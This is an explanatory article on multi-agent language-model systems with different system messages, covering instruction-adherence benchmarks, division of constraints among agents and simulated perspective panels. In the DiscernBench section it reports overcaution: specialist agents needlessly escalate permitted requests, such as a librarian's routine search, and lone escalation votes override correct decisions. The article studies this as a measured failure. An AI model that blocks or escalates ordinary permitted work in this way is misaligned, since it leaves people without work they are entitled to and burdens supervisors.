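# Reconciling perspectives and constraints with several language models under different system messages

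## What these systems are and how adherence is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from text to produce text, and one trained model can follow many different instructions. Some systems run several models, or several copies of one model, each with different standing instructions. One copy might enforce a spending rule while another represents the sales staff. The copies then criticise one another's drafts, bargain or vote until one answer remains. Designers hope that this answer will meet more requirements, or fairly represent more points of view, than one model's answer would if that model received all the instructions at once. Whether it does depends partly on how well a single model handles all the instructions, and partly on how success is measured.

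### System messages and agents

A system message is a block of instructions placed before a conversation, which the model is trained to follow throughout. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SYSBENCH*, describe its usual contents as a role, background information, guidelines and an output format, and they trace the use of system messages to ChatGPT. A developer normally writes the system message once, at the start of a session, and expects the model to follow it at every later turn. A user message is whatever the person types at a given turn. If the two conflict, the model should follow the system message.

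System messages and user messages differ only slightly in mechanical terms. Both reach the model in one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and only a marker at the start of each passage distinguishes them. To test how much the marker matters, Qin and colleagues relabelled system messages as user messages and measured the model's attention to the same text, which is the weight it gives to those tokens as it produces the next one. Attention hardly changed, and they conclude that models learn to obey system messages mostly from their training data. Models do not always obey them. GPT-4o satisfied every relevant constraint in 77.8% of turns when the user's request was compatible with the system message, and in 71.4% when the request contradicted it. For Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model, the figures were 67.4% and 52.6%.

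An agent is usually defined as an autonomous system that reasons, plans, remembers and uses tools, as in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies. For debate and negotiation, a simpler definition is enough, in which an agent is one run of a language model under its own system message. To create three agents from one base model, a program sends the model three requests, each with a different system message followed by that agent's own record of the conversation. All three agents use the same trained parameters. One agent's instructions and drafts are available to another only if the program copies them across.

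This is easy to set up, but agents with the same base model share its gaps in knowledge, regardless of their system messages. Also, only text keeps an agent in its role, so the agent may gradually depart from its instructions over a long exchange (role drift).

### Planning a meeting with several agents

Suppose an organisation has to plan a one-day meeting for 40 people. The day may cost at most €6,000, every room must have step-free access, the menu must be vegan, and the meeting must end by 16:00. These are hard constraints, so a plan that costs €6,100 fails no matter how good the rest of it is.

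The departments also have preferences. Engineering would like a long workshop, sales a venue near the station and time to talk over lunch, and human resources a late start for people who travel in. A plan should satisfy these preferences as far as it can, and people can trade them against one another. Sales, for example, might accept a longer walk from the station in return for a longer lunch. Somebody has to decide which requirements are constraints and which are preferences, because a system that mistakes the ramp for a preference may trade it away.

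A perspective is a way of judging plans that belongs to a group, a culture or a value. It is broader than a list of preferences because it also applies to features that nobody listed beforehand. Engineering's list may not mention rooms, for example, but an engineer would object at once to a venue with only one small room. This makes a perspective much harder to score than a hard constraint such as a cost limit, which anyone with the invoice can check. Only people who hold the perspective can really confirm that an agent has represented it well.

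A typical system would handle the meeting in four steps. First, a designer divides the instructions among agents, perhaps with one agent for each hard constraint and one for each department. An agent's role is the task, area of expertise, group or value that its system message assigns to it. Second, each agent drafts a plan or an assessment without seeing the others' work. Third, the agents enter an exchange, where each reads what the others wrote and replies. One pass of reading and replying is a round, and a moderator that represents no side may manage it. Finally, the system combines the results by a vote or through a final model that reads all the outputs and writes the plan. Some systems leave out a step, most often the exchange.

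Motger and colleagues sort debate systems under similar headings (participants, interaction and agreement) but define debate more narrowly. They exclude a single agent that reflects on its own answer, as well as agents that do separate subtasks and only pass the results along. Their survey would therefore leave out a chain in which one agent checks the budget and hands the plan to another that checks the menu, although such a chain also divides constraints among system messages. They also count roughly a dozen design decisions in any debate system and warn that comparisons across studies are unreliable when researchers do not state these decisions.

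Systems of this kind date from 2023. In CAMEL, which Guohao Li and colleagues published that year, one copy of a model played a user who assigns work and another played the assistant who carries it out. Multi-agent debate appeared the same year, and Motger and colleagues quote three early definitions that differ on how a debate should end. In Du and colleagues' definition, several instances of a model debate their answers over multiple rounds to reach a common one. Chan and colleagues did not require consensus, and Liang and colleagues had agents argue "tit for tat" before a judge that decides the outcome. The survey includes 14 papers from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, but its search covered 2025 only to July.

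### Why many constraints are hard for one model

If an instruction contains twelve constraints and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of meeting all twelve is 0.95^12, or about 0.54. Nearly half of the answers therefore break at least one constraint. To raise full compliance to 90%, the model would have to meet each constraint about 99.1% of the time. Dividing the constraints among agents does not change this calculation, because the final answer must still satisfy all twelve. Division can help only by raising the success rates on single constraints or by catching misses before the answer goes out.

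In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested how good an approximation it is to treat instructions as independent. They attached between one and ten compatible instructions (such as keywords, length limits and punctuation rules) to each of 216 writing tasks and checked the results by program. They then predicted full compliance by multiplying the success rates of the single instructions. When they had measured each rate with no other instruction in the prompt, the prediction for ten instructions was off by 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used rates measured with all ten instructions present, the error was 0.02.

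Multiplying the success rates worked well in the data, but a model's success rate on a rule did not stay the same when other rules were added. In a companion test on programming, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time alongside five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. This drop is probably the best argument for dividing constraints among agents, since an agent with one rule to enforce works under the easier condition. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rules were simple ones that a program can verify.

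### Three ways of counting

Adherence is how fully an output meets the constraints the model was given. Qin and colleagues measure it with three rates, and an invented example shows how much these rates can differ. In the example, one model's system message contains the meeting's four hard constraints, and a user revises the plan over five turns.

| Turn | Cost | Access | Menu | End time | Constraints met |
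|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | met | met | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | met | met | met | met | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | met | met | missed | met | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | met | met | met | met | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | missed | met | met | missed | 2 of 4 |

The constraint satisfaction rate is the share of constraints met at each turn, averaged over the turns. Here it is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.5) / 5, or 85%. The instruction satisfaction rate is the share of turns in which the answer met every constraint, here three of five, or 60%. The session stability rate is the share of turns that come before the first miss. The first miss is at turn 3, so the rate is two of five, or 40%. Turn 4 met every constraint but doesn't count because it comes after the miss.

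The instruction satisfaction rate is the right measure for hard constraints, because a plan that meets only three of four constraints is useless. The constraint satisfaction rate suits preferences better, because partial success still has some value.

Metric names vary between studies. Harada and colleagues use the terms instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy for what Qin and colleagues call constraint and instruction satisfaction. SSR means session stability in SysBench, but in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) it means "soft satisfaction rate", the average fraction of constraints met.

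Qin and colleagues built their test from system messages collected from online logs. Trained annotators selected and refined 500 of them, and each was paired with a five-turn conversation. Each turn involved 2.4 constraints on average. GPT-4o, the best of 16 models on two of the three rates, scored 87.1% for constraints, 76.4% for whole instructions and 54.4% for stability. In conversations whose turns build on one another, it made no errors at the first turn in 84.8% of cases and no errors across all five turns in 33.7%. A model with a constant 84.8% chance of success at each turn would get through all five 44% of the time, which accounts for much of the drop. The rest may come from earlier errors causing later ones. When Qin and colleagues replaced a model's previous replies with correct ones, its later replies improved, and they improved more in conversations whose turns build on one another.

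Results also depend on how answers are checked. A program can count words, but judging tone or completeness takes a human or another language model, and language models can be too lenient. When Harada and colleagues tested tasks with five instructions each, a program found that 57.4% of answers followed all five, while GPT-4o passed 81.5% of the answers. A careful set-up reduces this problem. The judge in SysBench used checklists that annotators had written for each turn, and it agreed with human evaluators more than 94% of the time.

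### How much room a single model leaves

Short test prompts can overstate how well models follow instructions, so *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark from the system messages of 50 working applications, including the programming tool Cursor. Its 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, which cover format, meaning and tool use. Some constraints are conditional. For example, a rule for the meeting might require labels on every dish if lunch is a buffet. o1-mini met the most constraints, at 59.8%, and QwQ-32B followed the most instructions in full, at 27.2%. No model met more than 41.5% of conditional constraints. All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

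In AgentIF, unlike in Harada's results, full compliance is higher than it would be if constraints were met independently. QwQ-32B met 58.1% of single constraints. At that rate, it would meet twelve independent constraints together in fewer than one answer in 600, yet it fully satisfied more than a quarter of the instructions. Its failures must have been concentrated in certain instructions, presumably because some carry few or easy constraints and others carry many hard ones. The average rate per constraint is therefore a poor guide to full compliance, which experimenters have to measure directly.

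*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test on newer models. It spreads constraints over the turns of a conversation and scores only the last reply, which must satisfy all of them. It includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts, so the failures do not come from impossible demands. One part has 1,245 tasks with one to three constraints that a program checks, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 48.4% of these tasks, against an average of 25.1% over 14 models. The other part has 1,471 tasks with a median of six requirements that language models judge, on matters like tone, audience or scope. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements but passed only between 53.0% and 76.5% of whole tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The meeting's constraints look more like those in this second part,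 so its higher scores are probably the fairer guide to them. Changing the judge moved a model's score by about 7 points on average but hardly affected the ranking, so the absolute scores need some caution.

Xu and colleagues did not find the crowding that Harada and colleagues had found. As the number of program-checked constraints rose from one to three, the share of tasks passed fell from 33.4% to 20.5% and then to 12.5%, but the success rate on individual constraints stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, so tasks failed more often only because each had more constraints to satisfy. Three constraints may be too few for crowding to show. If instead newer models no longer have this problem, an agent with a single rule has less of an advantage than the older results suggest.

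Models still make errors when given very large numbers of instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* reports that the best of 20 models reached 68% accuracy when asked to include 500 specified keywords in a business report. Long programming sessions are even harder. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, met between 60.6% and 80.4% of constraints but mostly scored below 10% on a measure of perfect compliance.

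The strongest models in these comparisons appear in *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks in which a run succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and respects the protection rules. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. But Opus 5 broke a process or protection rule in only 2 of its 50 runs. In its other 16 failed runs, it followed the rules but missed the goal, so an extra agent to enforce the rules would have had almost nothing to correct. The room for improvement in following rules seems to vary widely with the task, from nearly none here to most of the scale in the programming sessions.

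Some of that improvement may also be possible without a second agent. When Xu and colleagues let Qwen3.5 27B reason at length before answering, its pass rate on the program-checked tasks rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. With reasoning on, the Qwen3.5 models they tested wrote 5,300 to 6,100 tokens per reply, up from about 700. Several agents that exchange drafts also use many times the tokens of one short answer, so a fair test gives the single model the same computation budget as the group.

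## Dividing constraints among system messages

The most direct way to divide constraints among several agents is to give each agent one. For the one-day meeting, one agent would check the €6,000 limit, another step-free access, another the vegan menu and another the end time. Each agent then has a single rule to follow, and Harada and colleagues' models followed rules best when they had only one.

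Under this division, fixing a violation of one constraint can cause a violation of another. If the menu agent drops a caterer that can't cook vegan food, the replacement may cost more, which the menu agent isn't told to check. The system has to repeat the budget check after every repair, and a repair to the budget may break the menu constraint again. The number of agents also grows with the number of rules, which gets expensive for working applications with a dozen constraints.

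A coarser division gives each agent a domain. A venue specialist would get every rule about rooms and a catering specialist every rule about food, so rules that often affect one another can stay in one system message. Each domain may also have its own tools. The catering specialist might be able to write to caterers but not cancel the hall.

Some systems divide the work as well as the rules. Worker agents each do part of the task and follow the rules for that part, while a manager handles the rules that apply to the whole. In other systems, the agents only write checklists, which a judge uses to score the answer.

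### Local and global constraints

*Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024) provides a test for dividing constraints between the workers and the manager. After a manager agent breaks a task into subtasks, a constraint is local if exactly one subtask's result is enough to satisfy it, and global if satisfying it takes the results of two or more subtasks together.

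In their system, the manager lists the subtasks and their dependencies and sorts the constraints itself. Each worker receives its subtask and the local constraints that apply to it. Before a worker starts, a supervisor agent rewrites the subtask using earlier results, so that "find a hotel in city B" becomes a search for a hotel in New York near the airport where the flight lands. Once all the workers finish, a deliverer agent assembles the answer and tries to satisfy the global constraints.

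For the meeting, the vegan menu is local to the catering subtask. The cost limit is global, because the hall and the lunch both count towards it. Whether a constraint is local or global depends on how the manager divides the task. If one worker books the workshop hall and another books the lunch room, step-free access applies to both, but the manager can simply give each worker the same rule. The cost limit is harder to split. The manager could turn it into two local constraints by allotting €3,700 to the venue and €2,300 to catering, but that would rule out a €3,900 hall with a €2,000 lunch, even though the total of €5,900 is within the overall limit.

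Zhang and colleagues tested the system on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and sights and writes an itinerary. An itinerary passes only if it meets every constraint. On 308 three-day trips, 42.7% of the system's itineraries passed with GPT-4 as its base model, compared with 2.9% for a single GPT-4 agent that alternated between reasoning and searching. In both cases, the researchers had told the planning agents about some of the benchmark's odd rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice or eating at an airport. Without these hints, the pass rates were 22.4% and 0.65%. With GPT-3.5, the system stayed below 1% with or without the hints.

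A single GPT-4 call that received all the travel information in advance, and only had to choose from it, came closer to the divided system. Its plans passed for 14.9% of trips with the hints and 12.7% without. The results for single constraints partly fit the distinction between local and global. The divided system respected hotels' minimum stays in 89% to 96% of trips, depending on difficulty, compared with 54% to 62% for the single planner. A worker that searches for hotels can discard unsuitable ones as it goes, so the deliverer has fewer unsuitable hotels to choose from. The budget depends on every worker's results, and the divided system kept within it in only 42% to 47% of trips. This was still far better than the single planner's 15% on the hardest trips.

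But the single planner did better on other constraints. On the hardest trips, it got the means of transport right 82% of the time, against 60% for the divided system, and its plans always contained complete information, while about a fifth of the divided system's plans were missing some. Some of what the workers found probably never reached the final plan. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, did the manager's planning and GPT-4 did the rest, success without hints fell from 22.4% to 12.7%. All these scores come from GPT-4-generation models and don't show how well a single current model would plan the same trips.

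### One specialist or three

An agent's score on TravelPlanner depends on finding information as well as obeying rules. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests how division affects judgement by giving models the same three criteria either in one prompt or in three. Its 600 scenarios are adapted from public records, such as aviation accident reports and emergency-management documents. In each scenario, somebody in an organisation makes a request, and the model must comply, refuse or escalate (pass the decision to a higher authority). Each action is correct in about a third of the scenarios.

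In one scenario, a chief pilot assigns a company pilot to a passenger flight at night. The pilot is experienced but has not completed the night take-offs and landings that the company expects on that type of aircraft. The correct action is to refuse, because the pilot knows about the gap himself and has the standing to turn the flight down. Every request appears in four versions: neutral, urgent, backed by the requester's authority, and phrased as an appeal to the team. The facts are the same in all four, so the decision should be too. Counting all versions, there are 2,400 cases. The majority view of three human annotators was correct on 96.0% of a sample of 600.

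Eight models handled the cases in three set-ups:

- **Direct:** one agent read the scenario and answered in one word.
- **Joint:** one specialist judged whether compliance would break policy, whether it would cause hidden harm and whether it needed higher approval. A final model read this assessment and decided.
- **Divided:** three specialists judged one of these matters each. If their recommendations differed, each specialist read the others' reasons and could revise its own. A final model then decided.

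The table gives accuracy and needless escalation, both as percentages. Needless escalation is the share of cases that the system escalated when it should have complied or refused.

| Model | Accuracy: direct | Joint | Divided | Needless escalation: direct | Joint | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 5.3 | 16.4 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2 | 64.3 | 55.4 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 56.1 |
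| Qwen-2.5-32B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 48.0 | 6.4 | 48.9 | 46.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.4 | 65.9 | 57.4 | 4.4 | 15.2 | 45.7 |
| Phi-4 | 68.9 | 67.5 | 59.9 | 6.9 | 29.8 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 55.6 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.8 | 57.8 | 53.2 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.3 | 42.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 59.1 | 59.9 | 55.5 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 28.3 |

On average, the joint specialist barely changed accuracy, while the three separate specialists lowered it. Sheshanarayana and Magar attribute the decline to splitting the criteria and then recombining them. That explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Flash very well, since its needless escalation rose from 2.6% with the joint specialist to 56.1% with three. It doesn't fit Qwen-2.5-32B, which escalated slightly more with the joint specialist than with three. Across the eight models, about half of the total rise in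 needless escalation already appeared with the joint specialist. So part of the effect seems to come from asking explicitly about oversight, whether or not a separate agent is assigned to it.

The extra scrutiny did make decisions to comply more reliable. When a system chose to comply, it was right in 64% of cases in the direct set-up, 79% in the joint one and 84% in the divided one, averaged over the models. Escalating a request that should have been refused also still stops the action, so the result may be a delay rather than a broken rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash escalated about two thirds of the requests that it had refused when answering directly. An organisation that mainly fears violations might accept the extra escalations, but a supervisor who receives more than half of the cases that staff could have settled themselves probably wouldn't.

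Division also made decisions less stable. The share of scenarios in which a model gave the same answer to all four versions of a request averaged 83.9% in the direct set-up and 72.6% in the divided one, and it fell for every model. Some of this drop may come from ordinary variation between runs rather than from urgent or authoritative wording. Sheshanarayana and Magar ran each case only once, so their data can't separate the two, and a chain of up to seven model calls has more places for such variation to arise than a single call.

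### The influence of a lone specialist

In one scenario, a homeland security analyst asks a librarian to find recent reports for a briefing. This is part of the librarian's job, and the policy and hidden-harm specialists both recommended compliance. With Qwen-2.5-32B as the base model, the system escalated the request because a concern about oversight outweighed their recommendations.

Sheshanarayana and Magar call this pattern minority-signal override. They measured how often the final model followed a recommendation that only one specialist had made. Mistral-Small-24B followed 69.8% of lone recommendations to escalate and 0.2% of lone recommendations to comply. Qwen-2.5-7B followed 89.6% of lone recommendations to refuse, and Llama-3.2-3B followed 80.5% of lone recommendations to comply and none to escalate. Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen-2.5-32B gave the most weight to a lone recommendation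 to escalate when it came from the oversight specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 did so when it came from the hidden-harm specialist.

Sheshanarayana and Magar compare these rates with a standard on which every specialist counts equally. That standard is wrong for hard constraints, because one valid objection is enough to rule out compliance. If the policy specialist correctly finds a breach, the final model should not comply, even if the other two specialists find no hidden harm and no need for approval. Ignoring a lone vote to comply may therefore be correct. The real problem is that following a lone escalation usually led to a wrong decision, about 72% of the time for Mistral-Small-24B and about 89% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

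Removing parts of the divided system shows where the surplus escalation came from. The researchers did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Without the oversight specialist, needless escalation fell from 23.7% to 20.8% for Gemini, from 41.9% to 22.7% for Phi-4 and from 7.5% to 0.6% for Llama. Although a third of the scenarios do call for escalation, accuracy rose by about 7 points for Phi-4 and 11 for Llama, and fell by only about 2 for Gemini. An agent whose only job is to decide whether a request needs someone's approval seems to conclude too often that it does.

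Removing the second round, in which the specialists read one another's reasons, hardly changed needless escalation for Phi-4 and Llama and raised it by 3 points for Gemini. The discussion was therefore not the main source of needless escalation, and the final model contributed more. A plain majority vote over the specialists' first recommendations reduced average needless escalation to about 15%, but left cases without a majority undecided.

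The specialists also had to recommend a final action, although each had examined only one matter. When they reported only their findings and reasons, Gemini's needless escalation fell to 15.5%, but its accuracy also fell, and Llama's needless escalation rose. Better reporting alone evidently does not solve the problem across models.

Two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, were more accurate with three specialists than when they answered directly. Both were far too compliant when answering directly, and when they granted a request they were right only 41% and 43% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B refused 33% of the requests that deserved refusal when it answered directly and 85% with three specialists. It also did better with three specialists than with one joint specialist. Qwen-2.5-7B did better with the joint specialist (57.8% accuracy against 53.2%), so its improvement probably came from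 the explicit list of criteria.

These results may not carry over to other systems. Sheshanarayana and Magar designed all three specialists to look for reasons not to comply, and none of them presents the drawbacks of delay. A panel with a member that did might escalate less. The strongest model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and current frontier models may behave differently. The comparison favoured the specialists in one respect, because they could write out reasons while the direct agent had to answer in one word. The direct agent still did better on average than the divided system, with far less computation. The printed prompts don't show whether the specialists' roles were in system messages or user messages, but Qin and colleagues' relabelling test suggests that this matters little.

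### Specialists that edit slides

Division worked better in the presentation editor described in *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026). Given a request such as "change the body font on every slide", a planner reads an outline of the presentation and turns the request into tasks for single slides. A dispatcher then identifies the exact shapes to change on each slide and passes them to five specialists, which handle text, tables, charts, layout and operations on whole slides. The system has 37 editing tools, and each specialist can use only those for its own domain. After each edit, a validator compares the slide with its earlier state and sends back any missed targets or unwanted changes.

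The test consisted of 183 editing tasks on 28 presentations that people had made for real use. A task succeeds only if every slide that should change does so correctly and nothing else in the presentation changes. This is a strict measure of adherence, close to the instruction satisfaction rate for hard constraints. A program alone graded 157 of the tasks.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the dispatcher and the specialists with one agent that had all 37 tools, and kept the planner and the validator. With gpt-6-luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, task success fell from 73.8% to 61.7%, a loss of 12 points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 17). For presentations of more than 30 slides, it fell from 58.3% to 35.4%. The single agent wrongly edited 98 slides, compared with 9 for the full system. It also cost a third more per task and read about one and a half times as many tokens. The researchers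 attribute the extra tokens to the longer list of tools.

These results are good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but they don't show which part of it helped, because the single agent lost the separate instructions, the smaller tool sets and the dispatcher's search for targets all at once. The pattern of errors suggests that the search helped. Most mistakes came in requests with a condition that applied across the presentation, where the agent edited slides that did not meet it. An agent confused by too many tools would more likely have picked the wrong operation on the right slide. But among slides that did need editing, 98.7% had no damage to other objects with the single agent, compared with 98.9% with the full system.

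An experiment that kept the dispatcher but gave every specialist all 37 tools could show what caused the gain. If success stayed near 74%, the small tool sets would not be the cause. Until someone runs this experiment, the result supports a separate step for finding targets more than it supports separate rulebooks.

Kim and colleagues also compared their system with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits the file by writing code. With Sonnet 5, the two had nearly the same task success rate (74.3% for EditPPT and 73.8% for Claude Code). EditPPT did less damage to the slides it edited but cost more than twice as much. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, EditPPT led by 66.7% to 53.6%, though this gap was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two systems differ in many ways besides how they divide instructions. Still, the results suggest that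 structure helps weaker models most, and in DiscernBench, too, the two least accurate models were the ones that gained from specialists. Kim and colleagues ran each system only once per task, so these differences may shift somewhat if the runs are repeated.

### Checklists without a conversation

Agents can also contribute their perspectives without discussing or editing the answer. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask one base model to write evaluation criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist). Each role writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 (polish) to 3 (a core need). A program joins the five lists and removes exact duplicates. A judge then checks an answer against every criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the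 criteria.

One example is a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A single generic evaluator wrote a checklist that gave credit for covering all the companies. The checklist from the five roles instead gave credit for admitting that this is impractical and setting a narrower scope. The single evaluator had apparently taken the request at face value, and because its checklist lacked the criterion about scope, a superficial answer could score well.

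Fu and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks that record which answer in a pair or set is better. With GPT-OSS-120B as both writer and judge, the five-role checklists picked the better answer 74.5% of the time on RewardBench-2 and 74.8% on JudgeBench, while the best rival methods reached 64.4% and 67.8%. On a third benchmark, PPE, the lead was smaller, at 57.8% to 54.4%. A small model trained with the method's scores did 1.7 and 3.4 points better on two tests of open-ended answers than it did when trained with the best single-evaluator signal. These results show that using several roles can capture more of what makes an answer good. The judging benchmarks don't measure whether a system would then satisfy more of the constraints in a given rulebook.

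No role receives another role's list, so none can persuade another to drop a criterion. The program also keeps criteria that conflict. For the meeting, "leaves time for a long workshop" and "starts late enough for people who travel" could both stay on the list, and a plan would score points for whichever it met. The program keeps similar criteria in different words too, so a concern that several roles share counts several times. Fu and colleagues defend this by arguing that agreement between roles may be a sign of importance.

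A weighted score like this suits preferences but is unsafe for hard constraints, because points elsewhere can make up for a violation. Suppose the meeting's checklist has a total weight of 20 and the cost limit has the maximum weight of 3. A plan that breaks the limit but meets everything else scores 85%, and it may beat an affordable plan that misses a few preferences. Hard constraints therefore need a separate pass-or-fail check before scoring.

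### When division should help

Dividing constraints is most likely to work when each agent can satisfy its own constraints without information about what the others will do, and when each agent's output can be checked. Otherwise, the final model has to choose between specialists with no evidence of which is right. Minimum hotel stays met both conditions, as did most of the slide edits once the dispatcher had named the targets. Checking improved the slide edits in the 57 tasks that the validator had sent back for another attempt, where 97.7% of edited slides had no collateral damage with the validator, compared with 93.0% without it.

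The decisions in DiscernBench met neither condition. Whether to refuse or escalate depends on policy, harm and authority together, and the final model had no independent way to test a specialist's opinion. In such cases it is better to start with one agent that has all the criteria, until a comparison on the task itself shows otherwise.

For the meeting, it would make sense to give the vegan menu to a catering agent and step-free access to a venue agent, each able to confirm its result with the supplier. The cost limit is easy to check but not separable, so it should stay with whoever assembles the plan, and a few lines of code can add up the prices more reliably than a language model. The departments' preferences are harder to assign because they compete for the same hours and money, and no program can tell whether a plan is fair to the sales staff. Separate agents would help there only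 if each could represent its department better than a single agent could represent them all.

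## Giving each model a group or a value to represent

An agent for the sales staff is only useful if it raises the points they would raise. Nobody can write down everything that a perspective covers, so the agent has to fill in the rest from its training. Designers can tell it whose judgement to use by describing a person, defining a named value, or naming a country or culture. They can also train a separate model on a group's own writing. These invented messages for the one-day meeting illustrate each method.

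| Method | Example message |
|---|---|
| Demographic profile | You are 58, live in a village an hour from the city and work part-time in sales support. You don't drive, and you look after your grandchildren after school. Say what you think of this plan. |
| Named value | You speak for fairness. A plan is fair if no group of staff bears more of the inconvenience than the others without a reason it could accept. Judge the plan by this value alone. |
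| National or cultural viewpoint | Assume that you grew up in Japan and have always worked there. Say what would seem awkward or impolite to you about this plan. |
| Separately trained model | Comment on this plan for a one-day meeting. |

The last message names no group because the perspective is already in the model's parameters. The designer might have trained the model on years of messages from the sales staff, which takes far more text and computing than a profile does. A profile leaves a lot to inference. The one above doesn't mention the end of the meeting, but a model can work out that 16:00 is late for this person. A defined value leaves less to inference, so it is easier to check whether the agent applied it.

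### Three aims a system may have

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) adopts three aims from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues. A system with Overton pluralism shows the range of reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerable system follows one perspective the user chooses. A distributional system gives each answer as often as a population would.

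Suppose somebody asks whether the meeting should start at 11:00. An Overton answer would explain why people who travel in like the idea and why engineers, who would lose workshop time, don't. A steerable system asked for the engineers' view would give only that view. If 70% of the staff favour an 11:00 start, a distributional system should give "yes" a probability of 0.7.

A system can do well on one aim and badly on another. The Overton answer must give the reasons on each side but not how many people hold them, while the distributional answer must give only the numbers. None of the three produces a plan all the departments can accept, so reconciling them takes a further step.

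### Panels built from survey data

Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2024) present *Plurals*, a software library for setting up panels of agents. They borrow from theories of deliberative democracy, which put discussion rather than voting at the centre of collective decisions.

A designer starts with the profiles, which the library can draw from the American National Election Studies, a survey of people's backgrounds and political views. If the designer asks for a Californian under 40, the library picks a real respondent who fits and turns that person's answers into a description. It uses the survey's weights when it picks, so a large random panel resembles the population on the variables in the survey. A separate template contains the instructions for playing the part. Ashkinaze and colleagues had the impression that models kept to their profiles better when instructed not to be "overly polite",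 but they did not measure this.

Next, the designer chooses a structure, which determines whose replies each agent reads. In an ensemble, the agents answer without seeing one another's replies. In a chain, each agent reads earlier replies, and in a debate, two agents answer each other. A graph lets the designer set each link separately, so the designer can give one agent more influence. For the meeting, every other agent could read the wheelchair user's comments before replying.

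Combination instructions then specify how an agent should use the replies it reads. One template favours reasoned argument, another gives weight to personal experience and storytelling, and another has the agent criticise and revise. Finally, a moderator can summarise the discussion or write a proposal from it.

Two checks suggest that models follow these settings. In the first, pairs of agents debated 30 ballot measures under instructions that differed in a single line, which favoured either rational or emotional arguments. Twenty people then identified which instruction had produced which text with 89% accuracy. The second check used named values. Moderators received a definition of either environmental or physical harm and had to refuse requests that conflicted with it. They decided correctly in 91% of 360 cases, but the researchers had written each request to raise only one of the two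 harms, and real requests are rarely that clear-cut.

The more important experiments tested whether real members of a group prefer text that a simulated panel of that group helped to write:

- **Solar panels:** GPT-4o asked ten simulated conservatives what they would want from a solar panel company, and a moderator turned the replies into a 50-word idea. Twenty conservatives chose these ideas over ones from a single direct request in 88% of comparisons.
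- **Charter schools:** Claude Sonnet drafted a description of a school, three simulated liberal parents criticised it, and an agent without a profile revised it. Twenty liberal parents preferred the result in 69% of comparisons with a single answer that Claude had reasoned through step by step.
- **Homeless shelters:** The same arrangement, with three simulated liberals, produced proposals for a shelter in the reader's neighbourhood. Twenty liberals preferred them in 66% of comparisons.

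Ashkinaze and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the large effect in the solar experiment. In earlier trials, directly asking for something conservatives would like had produced ideological pitches, such as a company founded by a veteran. But the simulated conservatives mostly asked for practical features. Their profiles included many details besides politics, which may have led them to raise concerns such as rural weather.

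The comparison gave the panels an advantage, however, because they used eleven model calls to the baseline's one in the solar experiment and five to one in the other two. No condition had a model criticise and revise its own draft without profiles, so revision alone may account for part of the gain. Ashkinaze and colleagues say only that the system beats a baseline.

Every panel also served a single audience. The experiments show that simulated members of a group can help a model write for that group, but a panel of conservatives and liberals might still fail to produce anything that both would choose. For the meeting, the models would have to produce a plan that suits both engineering and sales, because both have to attend the same event.

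### Models trained on a community's texts

*Modular Pluralism* puts the perspective into a model by training. The researchers took Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and trained six versions of it on news or social media texts that lean left, centre or right. These community models comment on a question, and a larger model uses the comments in a way that depends on the aim. To show the range of answers, it summarises all of them. To follow one perspective, it picks the comment that fits best and bases its answer on that. To match a population, it calculates answer probabilities separately for each comment, and a program averages them:

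d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Here dᵢ is the set of answer probabilities that follows from community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. If three communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the staff, and their comments lead to probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 for "yes", the combined probability is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.54. Errors in a community's share or in how it is represented directly change the result.

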